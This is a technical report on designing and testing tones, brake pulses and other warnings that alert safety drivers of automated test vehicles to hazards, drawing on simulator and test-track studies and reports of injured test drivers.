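A tone is probably the best choice for safety drivers. Its main disadvantage is that people have to learn what it means, but this matters less for safety drivers because their employer can teach them the meaning and test them on it. Speech is more useful for messages that can wait, such as a reason for ending automated driving at the next stop.

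### Where the sound comes from

A directional sound can help the driver work out roughly where a hazard is. In one study, drivers could locate a loudspeaker to within 10 to 20 degrees. At 50 m, that error is about 9 to 18 m, so a driver could tell whether the hazard is on the left or right but not which pedestrian it is.

Campbell and colleagues recommend a separate speaker for each direction, aimed at the driver's head. Using two speakers to make a sound seem to come from between them works less well, especially in noise. People confuse sounds from straight ahead with sounds from directly behind, so directional sound is most useful for hazards at the side.

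A directional warning can make the driver look the wrong way if the system has misjudged where the hazard is. If the hazard's position is in doubt, a sound from the front is safer, because the driver should be looking ahead anyway.

### Keeping the warning distinct

Campbell and colleagues suggest using no more than four different simple tones if drivers must tell them apart. A test vehicle can reach this limit with one sound for a hazard, one for inattention, one for the ADS switching off and one to confirm a voice recording. The seat-belt and parking chimes that came with the car add to that total.

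Routine sounds should be clearly unlike the warning, with a lower pitch, slower pulses and a gentle start. Sounds that resemble a warning in only some respects are a particular problem because people can be slow to classify them. In the simulator, people took about 1.5 seconds to classify a sound with all four properties of an alarm, but over 2 seconds when its only alarm-like property was that it stayed at full volume for a large part of each pulse.

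The hazard warning should also be the same in every car in the fleet. Lerner and colleagues found that drivers avoided crashes most successfully when the warning stayed the same over three days. Evidence is mixed on whether switching sounds slows people's responses, but a common sound is easy to adopt, and it means drivers don't have to remember which car they are in.

Using more than one sense can also help drivers tell hazard warnings from other alerts. *Buzz Buzz* reasons that drivers are less likely to mistake a vibration alone for a takeover request because those requests usually combine several kinds of signal. A test company could reserve combined signals for hazards and use only one kind of signal for any other alert.

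### When two alerts come close together

A message that begins just before a hazard warning could delay the driver's response to the warning. Lerner and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 36 drivers, who followed another car at 55 mph. When that car braked suddenly, the driver received a collision warning, either a pulsing tone or a brake pulse. In most cases a routine message, such as "curve ahead", had begun 150, 300 or 1,000 ms earlier. Half the drivers heard these messages as speech and half as a tone. Another 36 drivers did a similar test while reading numbers from a screen.

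Routine messages interfered least with the warning when they used a different sense from it. Drivers responded sooner to the brake pulse than to the warning tone, and the difference was generally larger when the routine message had begun 150 or 300 ms before the warning. At these short intervals, a spoken message generally interfered less with the warning tone than another tone did.

Surprisingly, drivers often responded faster when a message came before the warning than when there was no message. Undistracted drivers did best when the message came one second before the warning. Drivers may have learned that a message often meant the car in front was about to brake. Lerner and colleagues call these findings highly tentative.

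Their conclusion also assumes that the routine message stops when the warning starts. A test vehicle should work this way, and it should never delay a hazard warning until another sound has finished.

### How well sound prevents crashes

Two NHTSA studies of distracted drivers produced very different crash rates.

| Alert | Crashes on the test track (Forkenbrock and colleagues) | Crashes in the simulator (Lerner and colleagues) |
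|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 72% |
| Sound | 7 of 8 | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Sound with a light the driver could not see | 7 of 8 | Not tested |
| Seat-belt tug, with or without other alerts | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | Not tested |
| Brake pulse | Not tested | 5 of 36 (14%) |

Each test-track driver faced a stationary obstacle only once, about 2.1 seconds away. In the simulator, the car in front slowed to 25 mph but kept moving. The simulator drivers experienced repeated braking events, and many glanced up from the number task, apparently anticipating the next one. All the simulator events without an alert came in a warm-up drive, so some of the improvement from 72% to 8% was probably due to experience rather than the sound.

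The difference of two crashes in the simulator results is too small to establish that sound prevents more crashes than a brake pulse. Drivers responded faster to the brake pulse. The report on the study also gives the total number of crashes with these alerts as 11, but the figures in the table add up to 8.

The test-track result is the better guide for a driver caught completely by surprise, and it suggests that a beep alone is often not enough. Drivers who received a beep with the seat-belt tug looked up after 0.71 seconds on average, compared with 0.89 seconds for those who felt the tug without a beep, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 16 drivers who received both, 7 avoided the crash, compared with 8 of the 16 who felt the tug without a beep. The groups were small, so the beep may still have helped a little.

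A warning may reduce the force of a crash even if it doesn't prevent one. Lewis and colleagues tested distracted drivers at 65 mph in a motion-base simulator. Drivers hearing a warning for the first time were not significantly less likely to crash than drivers with no warning. But among the drivers who crashed, those who heard the sound with all five recommended properties were travelling at 31 mph on average, compared with 45 mph for those with no warning.

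Safety drivers should do better than these first-time users if they have practised responding to the sound on a closed course, but they may respond more slowly on real streets. *Buzz Buzz* cites a 2016 study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers took longer to respond to an audible takeover request, and took over less well, when there was other traffic.

### Alerting when the system is unsure

An ADS can sound an alert even when its confidence in a hazard is too low to justify hard braking. Braking hard for a false hazard may cause a rear-end collision, while a false chime usually distracts the driver only for a moment. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold for the chime than for the brakes.

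Suppose that a hazard is real with probability *p*, that a correct action has an average benefit *B*, and that a false one has a cost *C*. The action is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the threshold is:

*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In an example with invented numbers, preventing a crash gains 1,000 points and braking hard for a false hazard loses 50. If braking always prevents the crash, the ADS should brake hard when the hazard has at least a 4.8% chance of being real. A false chime loses 1 point, and a correct one prevents the crash half the time, because the driver may not respond soon enough. The threshold for the chime is therefore 0.2%. Between the two thresholds, the system should sound the chime without braking hard.

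The Tempe crash shows why such an alert has to come early. An alert would have been useless by the time Uber's system suppressed braking, but the system had been changing its classification of the pedestrian since 5.2 seconds before impact. An alert within about two seconds of the first change would have given an average distracted driver just enough time to stop.

The ADS predicted no collision during that period, so the alert would have needed a rule such as "an object near the car's path keeps changing category". On a busy street, that rule might also flag people waiting at the kerb, bicycles chained to railings and bags blowing across the road. Engineers can estimate the number of false alarms by running the rule on recorded drives before any driver hears the alert.

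The alert for an uncertain hazard doesn't need to sound the same as the warning for a likely crash. Campbell and colleagues cite an international guideline that warnings should sound different if they require different responses. The uncertain-hazard alert and the attention reminder both require the driver to look, while the crash warning requires them to brake or steer. The alert and the reminder could therefore share a sound, which would also leave drivers with fewer sounds to learn. However, drivers who often hear reminders may respond to a hazard alert with the same quick glance.

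### How false alarms add up

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that once every 500 hours a driver meets a hazard that needs a response, and the system detects 95% of these hazards.

| Rate of false alarms | False alarms in 500 hours | Real alerts in 500 hours | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 hours | 250 | 0.95 | About 1 in 264 |
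| One every 50 hours | 10 | 0.95 | About 1 in 11.5 |
| One every 500 hours | 1 | 0.95 | About 1 in 2 |

Detecting every hazard would hardly change the first row, where only 1 alert in 251 would then be real. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference. At the rates in the first row, a driver who supervises for six hours a day would hear three false alarms per shift and a real alert about every four months. At the rates in the second row, they would hear a false alarm about every eight shifts.

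These figures affect the threshold because the harm from a false chime isn't fixed. In the first row, about 0.4% of alerts are real. If drivers act in time on half of the real alerts, the threshold is 0.2%, so the alerts are worthwhile on average. If false alarms reduce that share to one in ten, the threshold rises to 1% and the average alert does more harm than good. In the second row, almost 9% of alerts are real, so they are worthwhile in both cases.

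Drivers may reject an audible warning even when its tone is appropriate. Campbell and colleagues cite research in which a tone that suited a collision warning with few false alarms annoyed drivers when false alarms were frequent. In another study, participants thought a tone conveyed the right urgency, yet more than half said they would turn it off. Medical staff often do turn off alarms that annoy them.

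This evidence mostly covers what people like and what they switch off. It doesn't establish how much more slowly a safety driver would respond after months of false alarms. Drivers can still learn to ignore a warning even if their company prevents them from switching it off.

### False alarms and unneeded alerts

An alert can be unnecessary but not false, as when it warns of a cyclist the ADS is already slowing for. The driver can see what caused that alert, but learns only that the system makes mistakes when an alert sounds on an empty road. Treating both as false alarms probably overstates the damage to trust. Campbell and colleagues note that drivers are less annoyed by an obtrusive sound when they can see its benefit.

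Safety drivers may tolerate more of these alerts than car owners would, because checking on the ADS is their job. An occasional alert for a real cyclist also reminds them what the sound means. But if the ADS handles every cyclist perfectly, drivers may come to expect it to handle the next one too, as some drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments did.

Unneeded alerts also affect how people drive. In the simulator study by Lerner and colleagues, drivers often lifted off the accelerator or moved a foot to the brake after a routine message, even when the car in front didn't brake. A safety driver who does this may switch off the ADS by accident, so a programme should count takeovers that follow an alert among its drawbacks.

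### Adjusting the threshold to the driver

A system that tracks the driver's gaze can keep its less certain alerts for when they are most useful. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center describes a project that used measures of distraction and driving demands to adjust collision warnings, partly to make them more acceptable to drivers. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that takeover warnings should adapt to the individual driver. Their two studies varied the time available and the position of the display, but not the sound. Participants were also typing or searching for things on a screen, which safety drivers must not do.

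If a test vehicle gave uncertain alerts only while the driver was looking away, and this was 10% of the time, the driver would hear a false alarm every 20 hours instead of every two. About 1 in 264 alerts would still be real, because the system would also stay silent for most real hazards. But the driver would be interrupted far less often, and nearly always when they needed to look up anyway.

Staying silent when the driver is looking at a hazard still carries some risk, because the driver may not react to it. Once the system is fairly confident that a collision is coming, it should sound the warning regardless of where the driver is looking.

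## Designing the brake pulse

A brake pulse is a brief automatic application of the brakes that the driver feels as a jolt. Drivers can feel it even while looking at a phone, and cabin noise doesn't mask it. In the simulator study by Lerner and colleagues, drivers responded faster to a pulse than to a warning tone. But a pulse also slows the car, which affects the traffic behind, and a driver whose car brakes automatically all day may not recognise the jolt as a warning.

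### What the driver feels

When the brakes come on, the car slows but the driver's body keeps moving at the old speed until something restrains it. The belt presses against the chest, the head tips forward, and the balance organs in the inner ear detect the deceleration. At 0.3 g, the belt, seat and legs hold the driver back with a combined force equal to 30% of the driver's weight.

Five settings determine how a pulse feels.

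| Setting | Meaning | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | The hardest braking during the pulse | A stronger push against the belt |
| Duration | How long each pulse lasts | More speed lost |
| Jerk | How quickly the braking builds up | A more abrupt jolt |
| Number | How many pulses make up one warning | A more recognisable pattern, but more speed lost |
| Spacing | The gap between pulses | Pulses that are easier to tell apart, but a longer warning |

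The speed that a pulse removes is its average deceleration multiplied by its duration. For a pulse of 0.3 g lasting 0.25 seconds:

0.3 × 9.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.7 m/s

This is about 1.6 mph. The real loss is smaller, because the brakes take time to apply and release. At a jerk of 3 g per second (29 m/s³), they take 0.1 seconds to reach 0.3 g and another 0.1 seconds to release, so the car loses about 0.4 m/s. Under Uber's original jerk limit of 5 m/s³, a pulse this short could not have exceeded about 0.06 g.

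Slowing a car from 44 mph by 0.7 m/s shortens its later stopping distance by about 1.6 m. Emergency braking to a standstill removes 27 times as much speed. The benefit of a pulse therefore comes almost entirely from the driver's response. If the system predicts a collision with high confidence, it should brake fully right away instead of first giving a half-second warning.

The pulse itself also has little effect on a car behind. At 44 mph, a car following 20 m back is about one second behind. If the test car stays 0.7 m/s slower for three seconds, the gap shrinks by about 2 m. The larger danger is that the safety driver responds to the pulse by braking hard. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes equally hard, needs a gap of about 30 m to avoid a collision.

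### How strong a pulse has to be

Drivers can feel braking as light as 0.015 g, according to an experiment with pulses of 0.01 to 0.025 g lasting 50 to 800 milliseconds. Their sensitivity rose in direct proportion to the strength of the pulse. At intermediate strengths, they detected pulses of moderate length more easily than shorter or longer ones.

A pulse strong enough to notice may still be too weak to interrupt someone who is busy. Tijerina's *Preliminary Studies of Mono-Pulse Braking Haptic Displays for Rear-End Collision Warning* tested stronger single pulses on six employees of a vehicle test centre. They drove at 45 mph on a closed course, sometimes while entering addresses into a navigation system, and stopped whenever they felt a pulse. The pulses had a jerk of 0.08, 0.20 or 0.32 g per second and lasted 0.25, 0.65 or 1 second.

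Drivers often missed the gentlest, shortest pulses. The only pulses that all six drivers noticed, both with and without the navigation task, had the highest jerk and lasted at least 0.65 seconds. If the braking built up steadily, the 0.65-second pulse peaked at about 0.21 g and slowed the vehicle by about 0.7 m/s, much like the worked example. The gentlest pulse peaked at 0.02 g.

Stronger and longer pulses also made people brake harder, even though they had not been told how hard to brake. That would be a problem on the road, where the right amount of braking depends on the hazard. Tijerina therefore ran a second experiment with seven other people, who followed a mock-up of a car's rear end while entering addresses. In some trials the pulse warned them that the mock-up was braking, and in others it was a false alarm.

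When the mock-up braked, the strength of the pulse did not consistently affect how hard people braked. They seem to have looked up and responded to what they saw. But they also braked on about a third of the false pulses. This braking was brief and mild, and even at the highest jerk it reduced speed by only about 2 mph on average.

One driver accounted for 40% of the unneeded braking. Each driver received nine false pulses, so that driver must have braked on nearly all of them, while the others braked on about two each. Seven participants are too few to show how common such drivers are, but a test company can find out during training which of its own drivers respond this way.

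### Pulses and sounds at an intersection

The most detailed comparison of brake pulses is in Brown (2005), *Effects of Haptic and Auditory Warnings on Driver Intersection Behavior and Perception*. Participants drove at 35 mph on a closed road in Virginia, wearing goggles that blocked their view for two seconds at random. They believed the study was about the goggles. On their tenth approach to an intersection, with another car behind them, the traffic light turned amber while they couldn't see. As their view returned, the car warned them with one of five brake pulse patterns.

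The braking was about 0.3 g in every pattern, and repeated pulses came 100 milliseconds apart. The most speed each pattern could remove is 0.3 g multiplied by its total duration.

| Pattern | Jerk | Most speed removed | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 600 ms pulse | 12 g/s | 4 mph | 7 of 8 |
| Three 600 ms pulses | 3 g/s | 12 mph | 9 of 9 |
| Three 380 ms pulses | 3 g/s | 8 mph | 6 of 8 |
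| Three 160 ms pulses | 3 g/s | 3 mph | 8 of 8 |
| Continuous 160 ms pulses | 3 g/s | Depends on how long they continue | 8 of 8 |

The groups were too small to establish which pattern works best, and their reaction times did not differ significantly. Drivers found the single abrupt pulse and the three shortest pulses more annoying than the three pulses of 380 or 600 milliseconds. Brown recommends using the lowest jerk that still gets the driver's attention.

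Three 600-millisecond pulses could cut the car's speed by a third, which is closer to automatic braking than to a warning. But the pulses stopped as soon as the driver braked, so most drivers would have felt one full pulse and the start of another.

Brown also compared the pulses with other warnings, using results from earlier parts of the same project. The times and braking figures cover only drivers who stopped.

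| Warning | Drivers who stopped | Time to lift off accelerator | Time to brake | Peak deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 16 | 0.62 s | 0.94 s | 0.64 g |
| Tone and light | 10 of 16 | 0.53 s | 0.93 s | 0.68 g |
| Spoken "Stop" and light | 16 of 16 | 0.41 s | 0.67 s | 0.70 g |
| Brake pulses | 38 of 41 | 0.32 s | 0.78 s | 0.52 g |

In Brown's study, 93% of drivers who felt pulses stopped, compared with 25% of drivers who had no warning, so the share who stopped was just under four times as high with pulses. Brown reports that drivers who felt pulses were 38 times more likely to stop, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The pulses clearly worked, but the spoken warning did at least as well.

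Drivers who felt brake pulses were the first to lift off the accelerator, but they then took longer to reach the brake than those who heard "Stop". They may have hesitated because they didn't know what was happening. In interviews, 16 of the 41 said that someone or something else seemed to be braking. In written answers, 14 mentioned a fault with the car. The first explanation was reasonable, because an experimenter with a separate brake pedal sat beside them.

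The gentler peak braking looks like an advantage, and Brown suggests that pulses could reduce rear-end collisions by giving the following driver more time. Braking was gentler partly because the car had already slowed. It averaged 0.35 g with pulses, whereas a driver who took 0.78 seconds to brake without them would have needed about 0.43 g to stop at the line. A pulse short enough to be only a warning would provide little of this benefit.

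### Adding light or sound

A second signal can help the driver recognise the jolt as a warning. In *A Visuohaptic Collision Warning Approach for High-Priority Braking Scenarios*, Maier, Hellbrück and Sacher tested this with Audi on real cars. Participants followed a trailer at about 37 mph while a visual task made them turn towards the passenger seat. The trailer braked suddenly, and the car warned them two seconds before a potential collision. The brake pulse peaked at 0.3 g and lasted 0.3 seconds. The other signals were a tone and a strip of red light at the base of the windscreen.

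| Warning | Average time to brake |
|---|---|
| Tone | 0.95 s |
| Light | 0.91 s |
| Pulse | 0.76 s |
| Tone and light together | 0.63 s |
| Tone and pulse together | 0.59 s |
| Light and pulse together | 0.49 s |

Adding the light to the pulse saved more than a quarter of a second, or over 4 m at that speed. Maier and colleagues suggest that the red flash reminds drivers of brake lights, so both signals point to the same action.

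The results probably understate the effect of adding sound, because the tone was only 55 dB, far quieter than the 75 dBA that seems a sensible starting point for a test vehicle. The difference between adding light and adding sound to the pulse was only borderline statistically significant, and a louder tone might have eliminated it.

Timing mattered more than the choice of signals. Drivers braked significantly later when the two signals started 0.3 or 0.6 seconds apart than when they started together. This is partly because braking time was measured from the first signal, and drivers had only that signal until the second one started. But the result also means there is no reason to delay one of the signals.

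Brown tested the three 600-millisecond pulses with a voice that urgently said "Stop". All eight drivers stopped, even though the warning came about 7.6 m later than in the first experiment, but eight people are too few to show that the voice improved on pulses alone. Their descriptions are more informative, because most mentioned the voice first and some mentioned the braking only when an interviewer asked. The voice seems to have made the jolt less puzzling by giving drivers a clear explanation for it.

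Adding signals to an alert can slow a driver's response. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2008), in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies*, combined a light, a tone, a vibrating seat and a brake pulse. Drivers who received all four took more than 0.4 seconds longer to brake than drivers who received only the light and tone. One explanation Lee and colleagues offer is that drivers mistook the combination for several separate messages. The signals ran on different rhythms, with cycles of 2.1 seconds for the tone, 2.25 seconds for the seat and 0.4 seconds for the pulse.

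A brake pulse and a tone that start together seem a good combination for a test vehicle. The tone should be the hazard warning the driver already knows. The light strip is worth testing as a third signal, but worth keeping only if it improves on the pulse and tone alone.

### When the car already brakes for itself

Most of this evidence comes from people who were controlling their own speed, so a jolt from the brakes was strange when they hadn't touched the pedal. A safety driver's car normally brakes on its own. The driver could therefore take a pulse to mean that the ADS has detected the hazard and is responding to it, which is the opposite of what the designer intends.

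The study by Lee and colleagues is useful because 48 of its 60 drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They drove a motion simulator for 35 minutes at 65 mph and periodically counted numbers on a screen. The system could brake at up to 0.25 g by itself. Twice, the situation required braking at more than 0.6 g, so the driver had to step in.

With adaptive cruise control, a light and a brake pulse worked about as well as a light and a tone. Drivers using the system also kept as much distance in these emergencies as the 12 people driving without it, and only four crashes occurred in the whole experiment. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the pulse itself, because drivers may not have felt it. The pulse peaked at just 0.015 g and came when the car was already braking at 0.25 g, about 17 times as hard.

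Lee and colleagues think the system's own braking may have helped bring drivers back to the task, because it began 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the warning. If so, ordinary automatic braking can work as a cue. Drivers responded to 45% of the moderate events, which the car could handle alone, so they did not simply assume that it would cope.

That finding may not carry over to safety drivers. The participants were still steering and faced 14 traffic events in just over half an hour, plus seven occasions when the system braked for no reason. They also knew that the system had limited braking power. The driver of a mature prototype has less to do and more reason to expect the car to complete the braking itself.

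Tijerina's second experiment also used adaptive cruise control to maintain the gap before each pulse. But drivers knew they were responsible for stopping if the car ahead braked, so they had no reason to expect the system to do it.

Some designers have avoided the problem. Riley, Kuo and colleagues (2002), in *Development of a Haptic Braking System as an ACC Vehicle FCW Measure*, describe a prototype with both adaptive cruise control and a pulsing brake. They saw the pulse as a likely candidate for imminent collision alerts when the driver was not using adaptive cruise control. A safety driver's car is in automated mode for most of the shift, so a pulse limited to manual driving would rarely be used.

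A false pulse can also have a worse result in a test vehicle than in an ordinary car. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 78% of drivers moved a foot to the brake or held it there after a false collision warning, and 57% pressed the pedal. The type of alert made no significant difference. A light tap slows an ordinary car slightly, but in Uber's vehicles it also ended automated driving, so a startled driver could take control without meaning to.

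### Sudden braking and injured test drivers

Many safety drivers already feel jolts with no obvious cause, and some have been hurt. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch examined injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash among them.

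BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. According to SlashGear, current Zoox drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

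Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of test miles with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles driven. But miles driven are a poor measure of danger at work. At an average of 25 mph, a million miles takes 40,000 hours, about a year's work for 20 full-time drivers. A few injuries among so few people would be a serious problem for an employer.

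These reports concern hard braking and sudden changes of direction, and don't give the deceleration or jerk, so they don't show that mild pulses injure anyone. One second of braking at 0.92 g removes about 9 m/s, over 12 times as much speed as the pulse in the worked example. The records also include the number of injuries but not how many times the cars braked hard without hurting anyone.

They still give designers a reason to keep pulses gentle. Participants in the experiments felt a few pulses in one session, sitting normally, and had usually passed a health screening or at least volunteered. A safety driver may feel pulses for months, perhaps with a sore neck or while turning to check a blind spot. A company should record every pulse, ask drivers about pain, and switch the pulse off for anyone recovering from an injury.

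The injuries also make the recognition problem worse. A driver whose car often brakes for imaginary debris will probably take a single jolt as another ADS mistake. They may look up, see nothing obvious and relax, or cancel the braking just when it is needed.

### Making the pulse recognisable

The pulse needs a pattern that the ADS does not produce by accident. A single application of the brakes, however sharp, can look like hesitation by the ADS. Two short pulses with a clear gap between them are less likely to occur in normal driving. Engineers can check this by searching recorded drives for that pattern before putting it in a car.

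The gap should be longer than the 100 milliseconds Brown used. Brown cites research in which older people could not distinguish vibrations less than 150 milliseconds apart, although younger people could at 25 milliseconds. Braking involves the whole body and may feel different, but a gap of 200 milliseconds adds very little time.

A reasonable first version for closed-course testing would be:

- two pulses, each lasting 200 milliseconds, with a gap of 200 milliseconds;
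- a peak of 0.2 g;
- a jerk of about 20 m/s³, the limit that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash;
- the usual hazard tone, starting at the same moment as the first pulse.

At that jerk, each pulse takes 0.1 seconds to build up and 0.1 seconds to fade. The pair would slow the vehicle by about 0.4 m/s, or just under 1 mph. Their peak is similar to that of the single pulses that Tijerina's drivers noticed reliably, but each pulse is much shorter, so drivers might miss them. Lengthening the pulses slightly would be a better first adjustment than making them more abrupt.

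The tone should always accompany the pulse during automated driving. Without the tone, drivers cannot reliably recognize the jolt as a warning. The tone also ensures that drivers are still warned when the car has to leave out the pulse.

Drivers need to feel the pulse in training, mixed with ordinary braking by the ADS, until they can tell the two apart. In a 2001 truck study by Shutko, which Brown describes, a one-second pulse led to significantly fewer collisions than no warning, but one unprepared driver thought his fuel lines had jammed and pressed the accelerator to clear them. A safety driver is unlikely to make that mistake, but could easily assume that the ADS had a fault and look at the console.

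A pulse also suits only hazard alerts and perhaps reminders to a driver who has ignored earlier ones. A 2-second attention timer could trigger dozens of reminders an hour, and braking for each one would disturb traffic and soon make the pulse meaningless. Because a false pulse does more harm than a false chime, the pulse also needs a higher confidence threshold than the chime that signals an uncertain hazard.

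The pulse is likely to be clearest when a separate collision warning system detects a hazard while the ADS is holding a steady speed. The driver feels a sudden change, and the ADS has probably missed the hazard. If the ADS is already braking hard enough, the driver doesn't need a pulse. If it is braking too gently, a pulse is difficult to feel, so the car should rely on the tone and brake harder.

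### Settling conflicting brake commands

A test vehicle may receive brake commands from the driver, the ADS, automatic emergency braking and the pulse at the same time. Without a rule for choosing among them, the pulse could cause the kind of conflict that was one reason Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

The simplest rule is that the car always applies the strongest braking requested by the driver or any system. The pulse can then increase braking but never reduce it. If the ADS is slowing the car at 0.15 g, a 0.2 g pulse raises the braking to 0.2 g, and it returns to 0.15 g when the pulse ends. If the ADS is already braking at 0.25 g, the same pulse has no effect.

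Three further rules would cover most of the remaining conflicts:

1. **Emergency braking starts at once.** It must not wait for the pulse to finish. Two pulses and their gap take 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph travels almost 12 m.
2. **The driver's foot cancels any remaining pulses.** The car should hold its current braking until the driver's own braking matches it. Several of Brown's participants felt that the car was slow to respond to their pedal, which is the last thing a driver in an emergency should feel.
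3. **The ADS knows that a pulse is happening.** Otherwise it may accelerate to recover the lost speed, or treat the unexpected braking as a fault and disengage.

The log should also record which system triggered each brake application. Without that record, engineers reviewing a complaint about sudden braking can't tell a deliberate warning from an ADS error.

### When not to pulse

Even a 0.2 g brake pulse could make the tyres slide on ice, which may allow a car only about 0.1 g of braking. A joint project by General Motors and Ford tested a 0.24 g pulse lasting 0.6 seconds, and in 1999 it decided not to recommend brake pulses. Brown lists slippery surfaces among the unresolved problems, along with delays before drivers braked and movements of their feet and bodies.

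A turn uses some of the same grip. A car cornering at 0.3 g while braking at 0.2 g needs about 0.36 g in total, because the two forces act at right angles:

√(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36

A dry road offers more than twice that, but packed snow may not. A pulse could also make the driver stop when the car may need to keep moving, such as when it is turning across oncoming traffic, when it is on a level crossing, or when the danger is a vehicle coming from behind.

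A brake pulse can increase the risk that a close follower hits the car from behind, and other vehicles often ran into the back of Uber's test cars. But if the hazard ahead is real, the driver may have to brake regardless of what is behind. One solution is to use the tone without the pulse when the hazard is uncertain and the following car is less than about 1.5 seconds away. Once a collision ahead is likely, the car should no longer hold back from warning its driver or braking because of the follower.

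Checking these conditions requires data on road grip, steering angle and the traffic behind the car. If any of that data is missing, leaving out the pulse is safer, since the driver still hears the tone.

### Vibrating or tugging instead

Other warnings can reach the driver by touch without slowing the car. Most of them avoid the problems with slippery roads and following traffic, but several don't suit the way safety drivers sit.

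| Warning | Main advantage | Main problem for a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Seat vibration | Reaches the driver whatever their hands and feet are doing | Doesn't suggest braking |
| Seat-belt tug | Feels similar to braking but doesn't slow the car | Needs a motorised belt |
| Steering-wheel vibration | Easy to feel with hands on the wheel | Hands may be hovering above the wheel |
| Steering-wheel torque | Can point towards a direction | May feel like ADS steering or provoke the wrong response |
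| Push from the accelerator pedal | Can encourage the driver to slow down | The foot may be above the brake |

A driver in the hovering posture that Uber required would feel neither a vibrating wheel nor a push from the accelerator.

Turning the wheel for the driver also risks making them steer the wrong way. Brown describes a 2003 simulator study by Suzuki and Jansson in which a tug on the wheel was meant to guide 24 drivers back into their lane. When the tug came unexpectedly, half of those who felt it steered against it and drifted further out. Vibration caused no such mistakes. In an automated car, steering against the tug could also switch off the ADS.

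Seat vibration is a more practical choice. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, drivers who got a light and seat vibration braked about as quickly as those who got a light and a brake pulse. In another simulator study that Brown cites, 20 people rated graded seat vibrations as more trustworthy and beneficial than graded sounds. Vibration has no natural link with braking, but a company can teach its drivers what it means. It may suit attention reminders better than hazard warnings, since it can be used often without affecting traffic.

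There is a stronger case for using the belt tug to warn of an urgent hazard. In a test-track experiment by Forkenbrock and colleagues, drivers who felt a tug avoided the obstacle more often than those who heard only a beep. The driver feels pressure across the chest, as in real braking, but the car keeps its speed and its brake lights stay off. The tug is also easier to tell apart from routine driving, because an ADS that brakes gently many times an hour doesn't normally tighten the belt.

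None of these experiments directly compared a belt tug with a brake pulse. If a company's test vehicles already have motorised belts, it makes sense to try the tug first and add a brake pulse only if drivers respond measurably faster with it. If the company has to add a motor, it would need to make sure that the motor did not weaken the belt in a crash.

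## Testing the alerts and overseeing drivers in service

A company that adds a tone, a belt tug or a brake pulse to its vehicles needs to test the alert on its own safety drivers. A controlled trial can show whether the drivers respond to it, but only records from daily driving can show whether they still respond after months of shifts.

The company will have to design much of this testing itself. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), which covers partial automation, offers common terms for comparing ways of assessing a driver's state but sets no technical requirements. *Review of Driver State Monitoring Technologies*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, found no standards for evaluating aftermarket monitors, the kind a test company is likely to add to its cars.

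### Setting up the trial

An alert matters most when a trained driver has grown used to a well-behaved car, looks away, and the car makes a mistake. A trial can recreate that moment in six steps:

1. Recruit working safety drivers and assign them at random to drive with or without the alert.
2. Have each of them supervise a long, uneventful drive on a closed course. An hour is a sensible minimum, and a drive late in a shift is better still.
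3. Add a realistic distraction, such as messages arriving on a phone in the centre console.
4. Once the driver has looked down for about a second, stage a single failure. For example, the car ahead swerves aside to reveal an inflatable car, and the ADS does nothing.
5. Sound the alert at a fixed time before the collision. The comparison group faces the same event without it.
6. Interview each driver straight away, before they can talk to anyone who has yet to take part.

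Safety drivers are harder to surprise than members of the public. AVSC recommends refresher training with injected faults on a closed course, so a driver sent to a test track has good reason to expect a fault. The company therefore needs to give the driver a believable reason for the drive, such as calibrating a sensor. Drivers should still agree beforehand that something unexpected may happen, and they should learn the real purpose afterwards.

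Safety drivers can be fired for using a phone at work, so the company should promise in writing that nothing in the trial will affect anyone's employment. Some drivers will still ignore the phone. The analysis should include them, because leaving them out could make the two groups differ in more than the alert.

AVSC also says that a driver monitoring system should be mature before a company uses it on public roads, and should not be under test there. A new alert therefore needs its first trial before it goes into service. The company should repeat the trial a few months later with different drivers who have by then heard many false alarms. A large drop in performance between the two trials would suggest that drivers have started to ignore the alert.

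### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time to look up | From the start of the alert until the eyes reach the road | Treating a raised head as a look |
| Time to brake or steer | From the start of the alert until the first deliberate input | Leaving out drivers who never respond |
| Correct action | Whether braking, steering or leaving the ADS alone suited the event | Counting any response as a success |
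| Collision | Whether the car hit the obstacle, and how fast | Ignoring a much slower impact |
| Response to a false alert | Braking, steering or taking over when there is no hazard | Testing only drivers who are new to the alert |

For the comparison group, the clock should start when the alert would have sounded. Otherwise the two sets of times can't be compared.

Average response times can hide the worst results. If nine drivers brake after one second and the tenth never brakes, the average among those who braked is still one second. Reporting how many drivers responded within the time available is more useful, because a driver who never responds then counts as a failure.

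### Why each driver gets only one surprise

A driver who has just met an inflatable car will look out for another, so later events measure how a prepared driver responds, though they can still help to compare two versions of an alert. News of the trial also spreads quickly among colleagues, so the company should finish it within a few days and ask each driver afterwards whether they had already heard about it.

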